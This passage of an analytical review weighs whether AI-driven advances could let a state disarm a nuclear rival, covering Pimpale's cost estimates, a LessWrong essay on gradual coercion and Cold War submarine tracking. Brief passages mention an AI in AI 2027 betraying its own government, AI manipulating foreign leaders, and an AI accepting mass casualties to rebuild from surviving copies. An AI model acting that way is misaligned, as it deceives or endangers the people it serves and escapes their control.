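Winter-Levy went further in the interview and distinguished advances a rival can see from those it can't. If the United States used AI to analyse intelligence it already collects, other states might not know that anything had changed. They would notice if it filled an ocean with sensors or built a huge missile defence, and would have more time to respond.

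A simple calculation, which is not his, shows how much this matters. The window lasts for the time the defender takes to notice the advance and then respond, minus the time the attacker takes to put the advance to use. The numbers below are invented, and all measure time from the attacker's breakthrough.

| Attacker's advance | Attacker needs | Defender notices after | Defender then needs | Window |
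|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better software for existing satellite pictures | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| The same software, against a more watchful defender | 1 year | 6 months | 1 year | 6 months |
| Sensors across an ocean | 10 years | 1 year | 5 years | None; the defender is ready 4 years early |
| The same sensors, built by robot factories | 3 years | 1 year | 5 years | 3 years |

The last row shows why the argument in Situational Awareness depends heavily on robot factories. If the defender also had them and could respond in two years instead of five, the window in the last row would close.

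A disarming strike also requires several periods of vulnerability to overlap. If an attacker could find every submarine only from 2030 to 2034, but could not find the missile trucks until 2035, it could never destroy both at once. A fast takeoff makes this overlap more likely, because it could produce many advances at the same time.

### What they held to

Rodriguez asked how many of the obstacles to a disarming strike would survive a fast takeoff. Winter-Levy thought some technical obstacles would. Even if none did, he said, armed forces would be slow to absorb the new technology, and leaders would worry about legitimacy and public consent. He expected these obstacles to outlast the technical ones, but said nobody could know for how long.

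This is a good reason to doubt that a breakthrough would lead to a strike within days, but slow institutions can delay the defender too. If both governments take three years to act on new information, the delays cancel out, and the advantage goes to whoever learned of the breakthrough first. Winter-Levy's argument is therefore strongest where the attacker has much more to do than the defender. That is often the case, since the attacker has to coordinate a strike on hundreds of targets, while the defender may only have to hang nets and park dummy launchers.

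He and Lalwani also still thought leaders would doubt an AI that told them it had found every weapon. Winter-Levy added that states weighing the two risks know what a nuclear war would look like, but have much less idea what losing an AI race would mean, or whether it would be so bad. A leader who accepted Amodei's comparison of humans with mice might feel differently. Winter-Levy is probably right about most leaders, though, and fear of nuclear war would also discourage the weaker state from starting a war to stop its rival.

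In its written summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, 80,000 Hours (2026) makes the two guests' position sound firmer than it was. According to the summary, most leaders would not attempt a disarming strike without complete certainty, "which AI cannot provide". In the interview, Lalwani said only that such certainty was hard to imagine, and Winter-Levy said that how much damage a state would accept was still debated.

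### The early American monopoly

Winter-Levy's historical evidence for restraint is that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. He said American leaders did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor, and thought the public would not tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

Those years are a weak test, because the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and would have had to deliver them by aircraft against a very large country. It might not have been able to win quickly. The mid-1950s are better evidence for Winter-Levy's point. By then the United States had about ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, which is not far from the scenario in *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, and it still did not attack.

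However, both examples come from the same democracy, and in both the attack would have killed enormous numbers of people. Aschenbrenner's hidden drones, if they worked, might disarm a rival with far fewer deaths, so public revulsion might restrain leaders less. A threatened state also can't know that its rival will show restraint. Soviet leaders in the 1950s did not rely on American restraint, and built missiles and submarines as fast as they could.

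### How the Soviet submarine window opened and closed

The best historical example of a window of vulnerability is the period when the US Navy could track many Soviet missile submarines. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000) describes the method. The Navy listened with SOSUS, a network of seabed microphones connected to computers on shore. Early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to pass these microphones to get within range of the United States. A quieter American submarine could then follow one, sometimes for its whole patrol. If the Americans lost contact, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find the Soviet submarine again.

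This advantage lasted from about 1960 to 1980, although how to make submarines quieter was already known. A Navy official told Congress in 1965 that there was "no real magic" in it, only a long series of engineering improvements. American specialists kept expecting the Soviet Union to make these improvements, but as late as 1976 its new submarines were still surprisingly loud.

Secrecy probably helped keep the window open. The Navy tried to hide what SOSUS could do, for example by having its ships and aircraft use only passive listening equipment when they followed up a detection. But from the late 1960s John Walker, a Soviet spy in the US Navy, could describe SOSUS and American submarine operations. An article from *Undersea Warfare* magazine, reproduced by the Submarine Force Museum, reports that the Soviet Union used his information and other intelligence to restructure its naval war plans.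 The National Academies' *Tactical Oceanography Symposium* describes the quieting of Soviet submarines that eventually followed as straightforward but costly. The first Soviet submarine quiet enough to surprise the Americans, the Victor III, entered service in 1978, about a decade after Walker began spying. By the mid-1980s a later class, the Akula, could evade SOSUS.

The Soviet Union found another way to protect its missile submarines before it learned to make them quiet. In 1973 it began to deploy Delta submarines, whose missiles could fly roughly 4,000 miles. These submarines could strike the United States from Arctic waters near home, where the rest of the Soviet navy could guard them, so they no longer had to pass the American barriers. The US Navy then planned to hunt them there, but Cote reports that almost all unclassified assessments were pessimistic about its chances.

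This history gives the AI writers some support. The Soviet Union had strong reason to protect its submarines but left many of them vulnerable for years, even after it had a spy who could explain the problem. The American advantage also came partly from using computers to pick out faint sounds, and AI might improve this kind of work without anyone noticing.

But the window covered only the Soviet submarines. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union also had well over 1,000 long-range missiles on land, so sinking every submarine would not have prevented retaliation. The Delta also shows that a defender can make an attacker's technology less useful instead of matching it. For example, a laggard that can't build an AI as good as its rival's could still move its submarines to waters where the rival has few sensors.

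Outsiders also knew little about the window while it was open. Winter-Levy drew on the work of the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that the United States was much better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles than most experts believed, both during and after the Cold War. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises their research but expects sceptics to object to how often they write "likely" or "could have". Even so, their findings are a reason to be cautious about the critics' confidence today, because Winter-Levy, Fearon and other outside experts rely mainly on unclassified evidence, which once made Soviet forces look safer than they were.

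### What they recommend

Winter-Levy and Lalwani want governments to take a fast takeoff seriously even if they think it unlikely. Most of the measures they propose would be useful whether or not it happens:

- hire officials who understand AI and can turn that knowledge into nuclear policy
- bring nuclear specialists together with AI experts, including those at the leading companies
- watch for rapid improvements in rivals' AI
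- check nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, especially in cyberspace
- be careful with claims about the need to race or to build a "wonder weapon" first
- keep channels of communication with rivals open, pursue arms control, and strengthen the moral, political and legal restraints on using nuclear weapons

The monitoring and the reviews would shorten a window by helping a government notice the danger sooner. Building decoys or extra launchers in advance would shorten it more, but that is not on the list. Winter-Levy warned that such measures are expensive, feed arms races and can make accidents more likely. Still, a government that thought a fast takeoff was likely might accept those drawbacks, because it could not count on having time to build anything afterwards.

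The advice is also mainly for American officials, but in the speed argument the United States is usually the attacker and China or Russia the state in danger. American reviews would not protect Chinese submarines. The last two measures, careful language and regular talks, matter more to those countries because they could reduce fear of an American lead.

### Three factual disagreements

After these concessions, the two sides still disagree about how large a lead one state could gain. Aschenbrenner expects two years, while the leading company in *AI 2027* is a few months ahead. Winter-Levy and Lalwani give no figure. Winter-Levy argues that a lead is dangerous only if it lasts longer than the rival needs to adapt, so no single figure would settle the matter. A government could estimate the lead by comparing AI models, but it would have to guess about any that its rival had kept secret.

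They also disagree about how long an attacker would need to build and deploy what its AI invents. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* supports Winter-Levy and Lalwani on missile defence. It notes that even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for its Golden Dome missile shield is three years, which is enough time for a rival to build more warheads or sabotage the project. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead could develop a disarming capability in two to five years. Stefanick (2025) expects the protection of missile submarines to improve faster than the threats to them, though a superintelligence might prove him wrong.

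The rival's access to AI may matter most. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons will mainly give a threatened state time, which helps only if the state can use AI to strengthen its forces. On this view, Russia is in much more danger than China, despite having about seven times as many warheads, because it can barely compete in AI unless a country such as China supplies chips and models. Winter-Levy doubts that a defender needs to be at the technological frontier, since many countermeasures are simple. But netting would help Russia only as long as the leader's AI could not see through it, and nobody outside the relevant agencies knows how close those agencies are to that.

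The two sides are closer on China than their general arguments suggest. The essay's author expects a state with superintelligence to leap decades ahead, but also thinks the United States would "probably not" be able to undermine China's deterrent. China has its own AI industry, so it could improve its forces quickly enough to keep American leaders unsure that a first strike would work, and that uncertainty would give China time to improve its forces further.

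## Two 2026 essays by AI writers: cheaper weapons, and dominance without disarmament

Extra time helps a threatened state only if it can afford to use it. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks a state far behind in AI could not, because each missile it added would cost more than the leader would need to spend to offset it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is much more doubtful about disarming strikes, but suggests that a leading state might not need one because it could wear a rival down while the rival's weapons still worked.

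Govind Pimpale is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, and trained as a computer scientist. His article in *AI Frontiers* follows a much longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. Unlike Aschenbrenner, he does not assume superintelligence. In the longer essay, he imagines a period between 2032 and 2038 when AI can do almost all routine office work and most programming. Either the United States or China could be ahead. He puts the current American lead at about seven months, and thinks slower AI progress would favour China because its industry is larger.

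### Six requirements, and whether money is the obstacle

Pimpale lists six things an attacker would have to achieve together, the last of them political. He uses "nuclear taboo" to mean leaders' reluctance to use weapons that would kill enormous numbers of civilians.

| Requirement | How Pimpale thinks AI could help |
|---|---|
| Stop the rival from launching on warning | Find software flaws that delay or confuse its commanders |
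| Find and destroy its submarines | Make radar and laser satellites, and underwater drones, cheap enough to use in large numbers |
| Find and destroy its mobile launchers | Use the same radar satellites |
| Destroy all its silos | Make missiles more accurate |
| Intercept the missiles that survive | Put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Allow much smaller warheads, which might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions |

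He argues that these requirements have protected deterrence because they cost too much to meet, and that none is physically impossible. If he is right, much of the critics' case is weaker than it looks, because cheaper ways to build things would make the requirements easier to meet.

The argument works well for silos. Pimpale reports that a secret 1983 American study found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The argument also works fairly well for missile trucks, since radar satellites can see through cloud and at night, and more satellites would shorten the gaps between pictures. He accepts that a defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

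The argument is weakest for submarines. Pimpale says radar can detect a moving submarine's wake "in certain conditions", and that lasers could detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. A thousand satellites would scan the sea more often than ten, but they could not detect a wake that had faded before it reached the surface. A captain could also go deeper or slow down to make detection harder. Pimpale himself thinks that only underwater drones could follow submarines consistently, and that these drones still operate poorly on their own. Sanchez's doubts about new sensors apply here too.

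Smaller warheads would make an attack easier to justify, but each would have to land almost on top of a silo to destroy it, and would be useless against a missile truck that had driven away. They also would not reduce the danger to the attacker's own cities, the main reason Lalwani gave for expecting a president to refuse.

### The cost-exchange ratio

Military planners compare the two sides of an arms race using the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the ratio is ten to one and the defence goes bankrupt first. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for a missile, the ratio would be one to ten, and the rival would spend more on each missile than the defender spent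 to stop it.

The example requires a bigger fall in price than Pimpale predicts. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by "an order of magnitude", or about tenfold, by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. The price would have to fall a hundredfold to reach $100,000.

It also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. If AI cut the leader's costs tenfold and the rival's threefold, the interceptor would cost $1 million and the missile about $333,000, which still favours the rival three to one. China has its own AI companies, so its costs seem very likely to fall somewhat. Pimpale expects Russia to rely on freely available models several years behind the leading ones, because using another country's AI in its armed forces would be a serious security risk. In late 2026 the best freely available models were only months behind.

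### What the rocket companies' accounts show

Pimpale supports his forecast with the financial accounts of two American companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration, including finance, legal work and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on production. He thinks AI could do most of the research, development and administration, because that work is largely thinking and writing.

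Research and administration together make up roughly 49 to 69 per cent of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, one company would still spend 51 cents of each dollar it spends now and the other 31 cents, so total costs would fall by a factor of about two to three. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by about 80 per cent at the first company and 68 per cent at the second.

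Pimpale gives several reasons to expect production costs to fall too. Many of the people counted under production are engineers who check quality or run tests, and AI could do part of their work. Purchased components might also become cheaper. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference covers research and testing costs, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales. Military products carry further costs for paperwork and for staff with security clearances, whereas an AI would need a clearance only once.

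These are good reasons to expect a saving of more than two or three times, especially for military equipment. But testing a star tracker involves shaking it, heating it and exposing it to a vacuum, which takes equipment and time as well as thought. Pimpale acknowledges in his longer essay that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments.

The companies may also be a poor guide to a project of this size, because they make few rockets and so spend a large share of their money on design. An interceptor might cost $10 billion to design and $1 million to build. If a state bought 100, each would cost $101 million including design, and free design work would reduce that to $1 million. If it bought 100,000, each would cost $1.1 million, and free design work would save only 9 per cent. AI design therefore saves the largest share of the cost on equipment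 that states buy in small numbers, but Pimpale's shield needs a very large number of interceptors. Mass production would lower costs by itself, but a rival with large factories could do the same.

His estimate for interceptors on the ground has a similar problem. An American interceptor costs about $70 million, according to testimony to Congress in 2011, and sits in a silo that costs about $21 million. Pimpale thinks AI could bring the interceptor down to about $3 million, but not the silo, which is mostly concrete and manual labour. The two together would fall from $91 million to $24 million, or less than fourfold. He suggests keeping several interceptors at each site to share the cost. If ten shared the cost of one silo, each would come to about $5 million.

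### What a shield in orbit would cost

In his longer essay, Pimpale treats missile defence as essential to the plan, because some weapons will always survive a first strike. He wants several layers. Interceptors in orbit would hit missiles soon after launch, before they released their warheads. Interceptors on the ground would then attack any warheads that got through.

The first layer revives Brilliant Pebbles, an American project from the 1980s. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any moment most of them are too far from a given launch site to stop a missile. Pimpale assumes that it takes 10,000 interceptors to stop a single missile, and 100,000 to stop ten fired together from the same spot. He estimates that 100,000 would cost about $20 billion, half for the interceptors and half for launching them.

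Most of the launch saving would come from reusable rockets, not AI. Launching the fleet would cost $160 billion instead of $10 billion at the current price he gives, $1,600 a kilogram. The interceptors would cost another $88 billion to $147 billion at the price once forecast for Brilliant Pebbles, adjusted for inflation. The total would still be less than half of what the United States spends on defence in a year, so Pimpale is probably right that a superpower could afford the shield, at least for a while. But his $20 billion estimate excludes the cost of replacing the satellites, which last only a few years in low orbits.

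A country can afford a shield that still has a poor cost-exchange ratio. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18, and many times more for a modern missile that burns its fuel faster. The next table applies the price Pimpale hopes for, $200,000 per interceptor including launch, to both estimates. The third row is an invented case in which a missile releases 25 objects that all look like warheads.

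| Interceptor price | Interceptors needed for one more missile | Cost of cancelling a $1 million missile |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | $10 million |
| $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 |
| $100,000 | 25 | $2.5 million |
| $200,000, in orbit | 1,600 | $320 million |
| $200,000, in orbit | 10,000 | $2 billion |

Real long-range missiles cost far more than $1 million. But even if one cost $100 million, the side building missiles would still have the advantage in the last two rows, by about three to one and 20 to one. So by Pimpale's own figures, AI does not reverse the ratio for interceptors in orbit when missiles launch from the same place at about the same time.

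The ratio is much better for missiles launched far apart, since the same fleet covers the whole world, including both a truck in Siberia and another near Mongolia. Submarines are harder to counter because each can fire many missiles quickly. Chinese missile submarines carry 12 and Russian ones 16, more than a fleet built to stop ten could handle at once. But satellites move several hundred kilometres in a minute, so fresh interceptors might arrive between launches. Pimpale thinks the fleet could fully counter one missed submarine. A rival might also gather its submarines to overwhelm the shield, though he points out that this would make them easier to find.

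He relies on the ground layer for the rest, and thinks improved interceptors could very likely stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. America has only 44 ground-based interceptors today, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. At that accuracy, firing 11 interceptors at each of the 320 warheads, about 3,500 in all, would give a 95 per cent chance of stopping every warhead. Pimpale imagines hundreds of defensive missiles, each carrying tens of small interceptors, which would be enough. But the calculation assumes that the interceptors fail independently, and a decoy that fooled one would probably fool the other ten sent after the same warhead.

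### A surprise attack with a visible shield

Pimpale thinks a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind. Most mobile launchers would be in their garrisons, whose positions the attacker knows, and only a few submarines would be at sea. The attacker would still have to hit many targets. Lieber and Press, in a 2006 study he cites, counted 799 fixed targets in Russia and assigned 2,890 warheads to destroy them. The United States now deploys 1,770 warheads, though it has more in storage, and better accuracy might reduce the number it needs.

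The plan works best if the rival suspects nothing, but the shield it depends on would make almost any rival suspicious. Pimpale says the shield would be difficult to develop in secret, and that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its arsenal when the United States worked on missile defence in the 1980s. A government that saw its rival put 100,000 interceptors into orbit would probably send out its missile trucks, and could also keep more submarines at sea and put its forces on higher alert.

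Pimpale also discusses an alternative, an open build-up in which the leader would display its superiority and hope the rival gave in without a fight. This could avoid a nuclear war, but it would give the rival time to work on countermeasures. Pimpale expects the leader to win that contest because its AI would develop replies to each countermeasure faster. His confidence depends heavily on the cost-exchange ratio, which the shield does not clearly improve.

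It also depends on his estimate that a state could go from a sufficient AI lead to a disarming capability in two to five years. He allows three to five years to build missile defence alone, so two years looks too short for a plan that requires it. He says building hundreds of thousands of interceptors takes practical manufacturing knowledge that people often can't write down and AI may not be able to supply.

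The satellites would also be vulnerable while the leader was building the system. Pimpale thinks an attacker can worry less about losing satellites because the enemy would have few working bases left after a first strike. But the enemy would have all its bases for several years before the strike. A podcast from the research organisation Forethought covers ways rivals might fight an American attempt to dominate space, including jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and attacks on launch sites. The guest expects the United States to build a capability that could threaten nuclear deterrence, but to hold back.

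### What Pimpale thinks the defender could do

Pimpale grants the weaker state three main options. It could expand its nuclear forces, slow the leader's AI or negotiate a treaty.

More silos, submarines and trucks would help in the short term, because the attacker would need more weapons to be sure of destroying them all. Pimpale thinks this would eventually become too expensive for the side without advanced AI. Past arms races ended partly because both sides found them costly. If AI made the race cheap for only one side, that side would have less reason to stop.

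A state trying to slow the leader's AI would have to start early. In the longer essay, Pimpale points out that running a trained model is much cheaper than training one, so destroying data centres might prevent the next model without stopping the leader from using the current one. He expects a state to consider such an attack only when it was badly frightened, and by then it would probably be too late. This is a problem for the MAIM proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors, which relies on states being willing to attack in time. Pimpale thinks a combination of cyberattacks might delay a rival's AI by several months, which is short compared with his two to five years.

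He considers a treaty the best outcome for both sides but expects its terms to be harsh. He draws on a 1995 paper in which Fearon argued that war wastes resources, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to war. They may still fight if one can't trust the other to keep the deal, or if each has secrets about its strength or its willingness to fight.

A treaty would be especially hard to trust if one state's lead were growing, because that state could break it later, when it was stronger. Pimpale suggests that the leader could hand over some military technology or an AI model as a deposit, which the weaker state could use if the leader cheated. AI inspectors could examine secret sites, report whether they had found a violation and then have their memories erased, but the weaker state would first have to trust an inspector built with its rival's technology.

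Pimpale thinks the weaker state should almost certainly accept, because the terms would get worse every year. His own reasoning makes this less certain, since he says the leader would demand at least as much today as it expected to gain by waiting. If it could extract concessions worth 40 now and 80 in five years, it would ask for about 80 now. The weaker state would then lose little by refusing, apart from the cost of the arms race, and might gain a great deal if the leader's advantage disappeared.

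Pimpale discusses "doomsday weapons" that would spread harm without a missile as a last resort. He thinks they might deter a leader with a good shield, but would endanger the state that built them and provoke opposition from nearly every other country. Goldstein and Salib judged the extreme measures they discussed similarly.

### Why the second essay doubts a disarming strike

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, assumes far more powerful AI than Pimpale does but is less confident about a disarming strike. It predicts that American AI will improve itself until it is "godlike". The essay argues that a state with such an AI might be able to destroy a rival's forces, but could not be certain enough of success to justify trying.

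The author accepts most of the nuclear critics' points about the difficulty, and adds that an attacker might have to use many warheads on large areas of ocean. That would be especially hard for China, which has only about 600 warheads. An attack on the command network would probably only delay retaliation by minutes or hours.

Like Pimpale, however, the second writer thinks a combination might work. A first strike could destroy most of the weapons, and a shield could then stop the few remaining missiles. The two writers differ mainly over whether the shield is affordable. The second writer calls defence against a major arsenal "impossibly expensive", but allows that a massive increase in industrial output might make it possible.

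How certain a leader must be depends on what it would lose. A reader argued in the comments that an AI might accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side if it could rebuild from the surviving copies. The author agreed that a state or AI willing to absorb damage would need a smaller lead. A democratic United States would need to be almost certain of avoiding a catastrophic response, whereas a dictatorship might accept worse odds.

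The author added that automation could gradually change this for any government. A state that needs its people to run factories has a practical reason to protect them, as well as any moral one. If machines did the work, leaders could take greater risks with civilians' lives, as long as they were safe themselves. The author expected this to encourage reckless bargaining more than deliberate nuclear war. The argument weakens the objection that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter, which depends on leaders caring about the cities they would lose.

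### Gradual coercion

The essay's alternative is that a leading state would make a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war, so that the rival has no reason to retaliate. In the author's example, the United States wants Taiwan to become independent of China. It slowly builds overwhelming conventional forces, while its propaganda persuades the Chinese elite that a war over Taiwan would end in an embarrassing defeat. At the same time, automated attacks that nobody can trace with certainty damage China's industry, growth and military research.

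This goes further than the subnuclear dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because the author explains how a state might turn its superiority into concessions. The attacker also doesn't have to succeed on its first attempt. It could make a minor demand, watch the response and use what it learned to plan the next one.

It is hard to know where to stop. The author acknowledges that a leader's decision to escalate depends on fear for the regime, domestic politics or even personal honour. One leader might tolerate years of pressure, while another might react violently to something trivial. Small risks also add up. If each of 20 demands had a 2 per cent chance of provoking a nuclear attack, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack would be about 33 per cent. For the total risk to stay at 5 per cent, each demand could carry a risk of only about 0.25 per cent.

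The author therefore thinks the attacker's AI would have to predict or manipulate the rival's leaders very accurately. Their responses to earlier demands would provide some evidence, but mostly about how they react to small demands. The attacker would have much less evidence about how they would react to the demand that finally threatened the regime, and could not safely test its prediction. This is a weaker form of the objection that nobody can test a disarming strike.

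Manipulation might also fail against leaders with good advice. The author tentatively expects AI to be very persuasive to someone without AI help. A leader with a trusted AI adviser would be harder to fool, because the adviser could point out false claims and have the advantage of arguing for the truth. This protection depends on who built the adviser. In AI 2027, China's own AI betrays its government, and a state that bought its adviser from a rival would have even less reason to trust it.

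### Outgrowing a rival

The author also thinks a state might defeat a nuclear power by outgrowing it. If the United States and China filled their territory with factories that could build more factories, their share of the world economy would rise sharply. Russia would lose most of the influence it gets from trade and oil, leaving it with little except nuclear threats. The author compares this to the Soviet Union, which collapsed partly from the economic strain of the arms race without the United States ever defeating it in war.

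Historians disagree about how much the arms race contributed to that collapse. A nuclear-armed government can fall without a war, as the Soviet one did, but its successor may keep the weapons. Russia kept most of the Soviet arsenal and later recovered enough to invade Ukraine.

A widening economic gap might take a long time to matter. The American economy is now roughly 13 times the size of Russia's. If it grew by 30 per cent a year, far faster than any large economy has grown, and Russia's grew by 2 per cent, it would be about 150 times as large after ten years. North Korea still deters an invasion, although the American economy is already almost 1,000 times as large as its own, by Winter-Levy and Lalwani's figure. At these growth rates, Russia would take about 18 years to fall that far behind.

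A state in relative decline can also still maintain the weapons it has. Russia pays for its submarines out of its own income, which in this example would still be growing. Better sensors or interceptors could make those submarines useless, but that argument again depends on Pimpale's question of what each side can build and at what price. Relative decline could still matter politically if officials lost confidence in the government or ordinary people compared their lives with those of people in richer countries.

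### China, Russia and the smaller nuclear powers

The author's conclusions depend mostly on whether a state has its own AI industry. China's industry should help it protect its weapons and keep its leaders from being manipulated, so the United States would probably fail to overcome China's deterrent. Russia would be much more exposed.

The author considers the remaining nuclear powers the weakest. They have fewer warheads, which makes them easier to disarm or defend against, and most depend more on other countries. China, for example, controls much of North Korea's coal and food, which gives it influence over the country. The author thinks economic weakness alone could turn such states into vassals.

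But a small arsenal is not always easy to destroy, and Britain's is entirely on submarines. Small nuclear powers may also have strong allies. Pimpale notes that NATO members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, so a Chinese strike on the United States might have to disarm Britain and France as well, though he isn't sure either would retaliate. North Korea's dependence on China is a better example of the author's point, but so far it hasn't made North Korea give up its weapons.

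### How the two essays meet the objections

The labels for Pimpale cover the *AI Frontiers* article, with the longer essay where it adds something.

| Objection | Pimpale | *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find and hit every weapon at once | Answered: AI would make the necessary satellites, drones and missiles affordable | Conceded in part: a strike on the weapons alone would probably miss some |
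| 2. A few survivors are enough | Answered: a shield would stop the survivors | Answered in part: a shield might stop a few, and gradual coercion doesn't require a strike |
| 3. Nobody can test the attack | Conceded in part: a clean strike may never be fully reliable | Conceded in part: no leader could be certain enough, though the author doesn't discuss testing |
| 4. Command systems are redundant, isolated or automatic | Answered in part: an attacker might only need to delay the launch order | Conceded: an attack on command would gain minutes or hours |
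| 5. Weapons can arrive by other means | Answered in part: sonar near coastal cities could detect Poseidon, but the article leaves out smuggled bombs | Conceded: a shield would not stop torpedoes, bombers or smuggling |
| 6. The defender adapts | Conceded for the short term, then answered: the leader could reply faster and more cheaply | Conceded for China, answered for states without AI |
| 7. Organisations must build the weapons | Conceded in part: AI would do the design and paperwork, but production depends on practical knowledge | Conceded in part: even an optimistic plan for a shield takes three years |

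Of the AI writers, Pimpale answers the first two objections in the most detail, but he says much less about why a leader would trust the result. In the longer essay, he favours equipment that engineers can test piece by piece, and warns that never testing a complete nuclear-powered beam weapon would be very risky. The same warning applies to the whole attack, which he calls "massively complex".

Pimpale thinks the danger would exist even if the attack never became reliable, because governments that believed AI might expose their nuclear forces would build more weapons, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning. A reader commenting on the article at AI Frontiers goes further, arguing that governments could start behaving this way well before the mid-2030s, when Pimpale expects the technology. Mueller had already argued that expectations about AI could cause a war. Pimpale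 adds that such fears are likely to last, because a shield would take years to build, in full view of the state it threatened.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no reply to either essay from a nuclear specialist. Winter-Levy and Lalwani recorded their interview with 80,000 Hours seven months before Pimpale's article came out, so they were not responding to his prices when they expressed doubts about missile defence. Another reader at AI Frontiers objected that no strike could reach silos under hundreds of metres of rock. Some command bunkers are that deep, but missile silos are not, because they have to open at the surface to fire.
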